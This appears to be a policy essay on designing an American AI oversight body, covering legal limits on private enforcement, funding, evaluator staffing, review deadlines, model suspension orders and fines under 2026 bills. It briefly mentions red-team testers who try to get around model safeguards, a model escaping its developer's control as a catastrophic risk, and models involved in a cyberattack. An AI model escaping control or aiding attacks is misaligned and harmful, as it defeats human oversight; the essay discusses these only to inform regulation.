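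Critics of self-regulation draw different conclusions from these problems. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis is more worried about politics, and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Both have a point, but Gadinis's alternative would leave nobody to act when a developer ignored its auditor. Peer pressure had unusually favourable conditions in the nuclear industry, and shutting down Peach Bottom still took a government order.

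### The constitutional limit on private enforcement

American law restricts how much of this power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts have since asked whether a private body is really subordinate to a government agency.

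FINRA's rules meet this condition fairly easily, because the SEC has to approve almost all of them and can rewrite them. FINRA's power to expel brokers is harder to defend. An expulsion can take effect before the SEC reviews it. The SEC can suspend the expulsion until then but does not have to, so a small broker may be out of business by the time it wins its appeal.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA cannot expel a firm without prior government review. FINRA could continue the faster procedure, but it could not enforce an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had missed the deadline to ask for a review. The ruling was preliminary and did not cover fines. The court also refused to stop the case on Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's hearing officers hold government power without a proper appointment.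 In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined Alpine's request to take up the case.

The horse-racing cases concern a similar body. In 2020 Congress created the framework for a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the authority's rule-making power in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress promptly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court upheld the amended rule-making system but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC was involved. Two other appeals courts disagreed, finding it enough that the FTC could review every penalty afterwards and write rules to restrain the authority.

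In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three appeals judgments and told the courts to reconsider the cases. It had just upheld a telephone and internet subsidy fund that a private company helps run, reasoning that the company only advises and a federal agency makes the decisions. That ruling supports private bodies that make recommendations, but it did not settle whether a private body may punish first and face government review later.

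This problem would be severe for an AI body that could refuse to pass a model, because a refusal would immediately stop the release. In the safest design, the private body would test the model and recommend a decision, and a federal agency would make the final decision. NERC comes close to this, since federal regulators receive notice of each penalty at least 30 days before it takes effect. AI releases would need a faster review, or the developer would suffer the same kind of loss that worried the court in Alpine's case.

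The agency could not automatically approve whatever the private body sent it, because a court might then doubt that the agency was in charge. It would need staff who can understand a test report and disagree with it. The SEC has few reasons to employ such people, while the government's AI testing centre has them but has no authority over developers. Industry could pay for most of the testing, but Congress would still have to give one agency both expertise and legal authority.

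## Designing funding, staffing and sanctions for an AI body

Several bills before the House of Representatives in 2026 would give an American AI body some of the money, staff and legal authority it lacks, but each omits something the others include. The most ambitious was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of more than 250 pages that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, higher pay for its experts, and fines for developers. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

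The sponsors then put much of the enforcement into a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no money for the new office. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the testing centre a basis in statute and $20 million a year, but no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

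If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could order a developer to switch off a model but might have too few people to judge whether to do so. If it passed only the AI Security and Innovation Act, the centre could find a model dangerous but would depend on the developer to act. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

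### Who pays

The $100 million in the draft is an authorisation, which allows Congress to spend that much but does not require it to. The appropriations committees propose the actual amount each year, and Congress voted CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted to raise the figure in the AI Security and Innovation Act closer to $100 million. A House rule blocked their amendments because the House Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling, which is below IFP's minimum estimate of $26 million.

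Funding the body through annual appropriations keeps developers from using money to influence it, but exposes it to politics. On 12 November 2026, after the cybersecurity agency CISA had lost many of its staff, Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million to fill critical posts there, according to MeriTalk. Even if Congress approves the money, the new staff will arrive long after the old ones left. An AI body funded this way may also have to close during a government shutdown.

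The draft Great American AI Act would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses. A fee for each review would make developers pay for the work they cause, but it could be too high for new companies. If a body needed $100 million a year and reviewed 24 models, it would have to charge about $4.2 million per review to cover that from review fees, which a leading developer could easily afford but a new company might not. The body's income would also fall in years with few reviews, although it would still have to pay its staff and investigate incidents. Developers could also save money by labelling a major change to a model as a minor one.

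A levy based on revenue avoids most of these problems. If the large developers together sold $50 billion of AI services, a levy of 0.2 per cent would raise $100 million. The levy would grow with the industry, and a developer could not reduce its share by releasing fewer models or quarrelling with the evaluators. The body would also lose less income if it suspended one of its few large payers, because that developer would still owe the levy on the previous year's sales. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, puts its new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The law appears to extend this arrangement to large AI developers.

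Letting the body keep its fines would be the worst of the four options. At the draft's maximum fine of $1 million a day, raising $100 million would take 100 days of violations. As with NERC, the electricity standards body, relying on fines would also give the AI body a reason to look for violations, so fines should go to the Treasury.

A levy with its formula set in statute therefore looks best for an AI body, as it does for NERC. The body would still need an appropriation for its first year or two, because it would have to write rules, send out bills and possibly win a lawsuit before it received much money. Congress should also let it keep a reserve, since a few developers would pay most of the levy and one might withhold payment while challenging the charge in court.

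### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the usual rules on appointments and pay. It could pay them up to the vice president's official salary of about $290,000, roughly $95,000 more than the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much once shares are included. The exemption from appointment rules may help as much as the higher pay, because ordinary federal hiring often takes more than three months and a researcher with several offers may not wait.

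The limit of 15 seems too low. The British institute's experience suggests that a large team on good but not exceptional pay can do a lot. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay its critical technical experts above the normal scale, and its summary mentions no limit on their number.

Borrowing experts is faster than hiring them. The same draft covers contractors, consultants and fellows from outside the government who work on AI for an agency. Before they start, they and the agency head would have to certify that the work will not include inherently governmental functions. An engineer on loan from a company could then probably design and run a test, but a federal employee would have to decide whether the model may be released. This division is sensible, but the body would still need some expertise of its own, because the employee who decides has to understand the test. The AI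 Security and Innovation Act would also allow staff exchanges with foreign institutes, except those in countries that the law classes as foreign adversaries.

The body also needs rules for people who leave. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on its models, although Agarwal and colleagues' study found no support for the same suspicion about American bank examiners. An AI body could copy a rule from US bank supervision. Under the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, an examiner who has led the supervision of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not take a paid position there for a year after leaving.

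The rule is narrow, and it should stay that way for AI. There are only about ten leading developers, so banning evaluators from joining any of them would close off most of the best-paid jobs in their field, and many good candidates would then refuse to work for the government. A ban covering only the company whose reviews an evaluator had led would leave about nine others open to them.

### How many evaluators a body needs

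The number of evaluators depends on how many models the body reviews and how much work each review takes. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year. For each model, ten people spend four weeks testing it and writing a report, then two weeks checking that the developer has made the changes they asked for. The ten include specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry, people who try to get around the model's safeguards, and engineers who run the tests. Each model then takes 60 person-weeks.

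An evaluator works perhaps 44 weeks a year after leave and public holidays. If a quarter of that time goes on training and developing new tests, 33 weeks remain for reviews. The body then needs 24 × 60 ÷ 33, or about 44 evaluators. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of releases and uses IFP's assumed cost of $350,000 per employee.

| Releases a year | Evaluators | Cost of evaluators |
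|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | $7.7 million |
| 24 | 44 | $15.4 million |
| 48 | 88 | $30.8 million |
| 48, a third of which need four more weeks | 107 | $37.5 million |

These costs leave out managers, lawyers and computing. With $20 million a year, the body could manage 24 releases only if these together cost less than $5 million. The size of the team is the weakest assumption. Automated tests might let five people do the work of ten, which would halve the number of evaluators. But there could easily be far more than 48 releases if developers had to submit every substantial change to a model.

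The FRONTIER Act would move some of this work to private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Under Secretary would license them, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The auditor could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

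Auditors would reduce the number of evaluators the government needs, but the Under Secretary's office would still need staff to judge whether an applicant's test methods are good enough for a licence, and later whether they have become obsolete. Developers would choose their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had. The bill tries to counter this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and by revoking an auditor's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it.

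The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms would want to audit a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage without some protection, but under this bill a careless auditor risks little except its licence. Deterring carelessness therefore depends largely on whether the government has enough staff to notice it.

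### When the reviewer misses the deadline

On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review compulsory. Gottheimer had welcomed President Trump's June order on voluntary testing as a step in the right direction but said it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it or a substantially modified version of it. The agency would also receive information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans.

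The NSA would check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review the model, extendable once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But MeriTalk reports that the developer may release it anyway if the government does not finish in time.

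This last provision is a deadline default, a rule for what happens when the reviewer is late. It protects developers from an agency that delays a decision because it is slow or wants to avoid blame. But it also makes the agency's authority depend on having enough staff. Suppose the body has the 44 evaluators from the estimate above, enough for four teams, and six developers submit models in the same month. This could easily happen, since AI companies often respond to one another's releases with their own. The teams review four models in the first 30 days, spend two weeks on follow-up, and start on the other two on about day 42. That is too late to finish by day 60, the extended deadline, so two of the six models may be released without a completed review.

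If the body then lost a quarter of its staff, it would have three teams, and three of the six models could be released without review. An administration or a Congress that disliked the reviews could therefore make many of them ineffective by cutting the budget, without repealing the law. Developers might also learn to submit their models in the busiest months.

A government shutdown could have the same effect more suddenly. The shutdown that delayed federal agencies' security repairs in 2018 and 2019 lasted 35 days, longer than the first review period. Much of the NSA's work would probably continue because it concerns national security, but biology specialists at civilian agencies might have to stop working. The law should pause the review period whenever reviewers are legally barred from working. It should also start the period only once the developer has supplied everything the reviewers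 need, because a developer could otherwise gain from sending incomplete documents.

American drug regulation once had the same default. From 1938 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA gave the application for thalidomide, a sedative, to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She kept finding the company's data incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its American application. Under the default, the drug would have gone on sale if Kelsey had stopped objecting. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval.

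The opposite default also has drawbacks. By the late 1980s, approval of a new drug often took more than two years. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has aimed to decide by set deadlines. Approvals became much faster, but the deadlines may have affected the quality of its decisions. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

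A rule that AI developers must wait for approval could be expensive for them. OpenAI's sales in 2025 were reportedly about $13 billion. If a new model would have raised those sales by 10 per cent, each month of delay would have cost the company about $108 million in sales. Delay could also seriously harm others, for example if hospitals had to wait for a model that was better at finding flaws in their software. An agency that cannot be penalized for lateness has less reason to hire enough people to prevent such delays.

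If the agency misses its deadline for reviewing a model, whether the developer can release it anyway should probably depend on whether the release can be undone. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer could release it, because the government could still order it to switch the model off. If the developer wants to publish the model's weights, it should have to wait, because nobody can recall the copies. The agency should have to publish how often it misses the deadline, so that Congress can see whether the reviewers are short of money.

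### Orders to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure for switching a model off. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

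The Secretary would begin with a provisional suspension order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary needs a final order with a written finding. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

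The government loses out if these deadlines are missed, so it also needs enough staff to meet them. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. If the developer asks on the tenth day and the decision comes on the fortieth, the Secretary has five days to issue the final order before the provisional order lapses. If the hearing is late and the provisional order lapses first, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and can issue a second provisional order to the same effect only if the facts are materially different. A department with too few experts could therefore lose a justified suspension because it could not prepare its case in six weeks.

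An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless otherwise specified, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain the model slightly, give it a new name and release it again.

A shutdown order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) reports that the bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had been involved in a cyberattack. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland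 Security order a shutdown, in consultation with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. An order from Homeland Security on those grounds could therefore be unenforceable. Congress should give this power to one official, because a developer that receives contradictory orders from two departments will probably obey the order it prefers and challenge the other in court.

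The AI Security and Innovation Act would create a further obstacle by barring every level of government from regulating developers' related activities using information they give the testing centre. The ban is meant to encourage developers to share information, and it could persuade a cautious company to let the centre test its model. But if the centre then found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Commerce might be unable to base a suspension on the information it had received. It would have to find the evidence elsewhere or rely on an auditor's referral. The ban should have an exception for imminent danger, even if some developers would then share less.

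### Maximum fines against one company's revenue

California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table compares these limits, the EU's cap and the FRONTIER Act's two levels of fine with OpenAI's reported 2025 sales of about $13 billion.

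| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3%, or about $390 million |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties | $1 million per violation per day | 2.8% if one violation lasts a year |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 28% if one violation lasts a year |

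OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. This was a run rate, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, which for a fast-growing company is much higher than its actual sales for the year. Three per cent of the run rate would be $600 million, which overstates the EU's cap on fines by more than half.

OpenAI took in $13 billion a year, or $1 million about every 40 minutes. The state fines are small beside that revenue, but they enforce duties that cost fairly little to meet, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. A company saves little by breaking such a rule, so under the deterrence condition a small fine may be enough, especially since the violation would also embarrass the company. The fine would be far too small to enforce a rule that delayed a release by a month. A court might count several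 violations in one case, which would raise the total.

Counting each day as a separate violation can make the total fine much larger than the listed amounts suggest. A developer that refused for a year to hire an auditor would face up to $365 million in fines under the FRONTIER Act, close to the EU's maximum. But a daily fine is a weak penalty for a short violation. If a developer releases a model on Monday and publishes the required report on Thursday, it owes at most a few million dollars, even though the public used the model for three days without that information.

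Even $10 million a day would be less than a third of OpenAI's average daily sales in 2025. A developer that earned more than this from a suspended model could decide to keep selling it and pay the penalty. The bill therefore lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. The court must grant the request if the developer has violated the emergency order or is about to, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

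The FRONTIER Act partly guards against the risk that the Attorney General chooses not to bring a case. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce its audit and reporting rules. They would generally have to notify the federal Attorney General first, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. If the federal case were then dismissed without a binding decision, the state could continue. State enforcement matters because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. The June federal draft closely tracked those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft also built on the independent audits in SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. If Congress replaced the state laws but left the new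 federal office without money, developers could face less enforcement than before.

### Contracts, registration and prison

A government can also refuse to buy from a company. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

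A purchasing rule is quicker to adopt than a general law, because the government already has wide power to decide what it buys. It would also influence companies that sell to banks and hospitals, because those customers may distrust a model the government has rejected. But it would have little effect on a developer with no federal customers. It could also hurt the government when the best model for a task came from a company that failed the review, and agencies would then ask for exemptions. Congress could use the purchasing rule to test a review procedure before applying it to every release.

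China uses market access more directly. Companies must register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots, before offering it to the public. Regulators check applications against a technical safety standard. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to complete its registration. Many of the requirements concern political content, so the standard is a poor model for what to test. But the registration system shows that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice, without fines, if the authority that controls market entry checks applications against it.

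Personal liability makes it harder for executives to treat a penalty as a business expense. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Prison is a suitable penalty for defying a clear order to switch off a model, because an executive cannot easily claim to have misunderstood it. It would suit a duty to have "adequate" safeguards much less well, because experts disagree about what is adequate, juries would struggle with the evidence, and some good safety managers would refuse a job in which an honest mistake could lead to prison.

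### The case against strong powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the draft Great American AI Act but worried about licences for auditors, because established firms often shape licensing rules to keep out new ones. Cato also saw an advantage in private auditors, since an administration could otherwise use unfounded safety claims to block the models of companies it disliked. Hiring better experts for the body would not remove this danger, because a politician can ignore their findings.

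Large developers can also gain from strict rules, because they can spread the cost over more sales. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this by tying its requirements to how much a company invests in AI, so that smaller firms can work on new technology instead of paperwork. A company must publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The continuous assessment by a licensed auditor applies only above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

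These thresholds protect small companies well, but they may become outdated. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing. The Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so such a model would stay outside the law until Congress changed it. The Under Secretary should be able to move the thresholds in both directions, perhaps with a waiting period before a lower one takes effect.

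Errors are harder to prevent. A test can make a harmless model look dangerous, and much of the harm then falls on customers who lose access to it. The June restriction on Anthropic's two models, for instance, also cut off people who used them to find and repair security flaws. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. The Secretary would also have to state what would end the order and decide within 14 days on any request from the developer to lift it.

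The most serious objection to a power of suspension is that it could be misused for political ends, as the unpublished letter to Anthropic showed. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order within three days. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove it was adequate. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with trade secrets and national security information redacted.

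These safeguards are weakest while an order is provisional. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary, a political appointee, would choose the hearing officer, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end under a provisional order without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it. An appeal to a judge within a week or so would reduce this risk with little loss of safety, as long as the order stayed in force in the meantime.

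An administration could also try to avoid the procedure. The bill's exclusivity clause covers only restrictions that rest at least in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter relied on export rules instead. An official could use those rules again, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that the restriction was really based on such a risk. Congress could close much of this gap by stating when the government may use export controls on an AI model.

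Expiry dates are a common compromise between supporters and critics of a new power. Most of the main provisions in the Great American AI Act, including those on CAISI, would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would end after five. The Cato Institute, which is usually wary of new regulators, considers the expiry date perhaps the greatest concern about the draft, because companies and the government would build an elaborate system that might soon disappear. An expiry date would also make hiring harder, since an experienced researcher has little reason to leave a company for a post that may last only three years. A developer facing an unwelcome rule could also try to delay until the law expired.

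It makes more sense to give individual orders short expiry dates and make the body itself permanent. An order that lapses after 90 days forces the Secretary to look at the evidence again, but letting the whole body lapse would also remove the people able to examine that evidence. Congress could still require an independent review of the body every three years and change its powers at any time. If Congress still wants the powers to expire, it should let the testing centre and its funding continue, so that the government keeps its experts while Congress decides whether to renew the powers.
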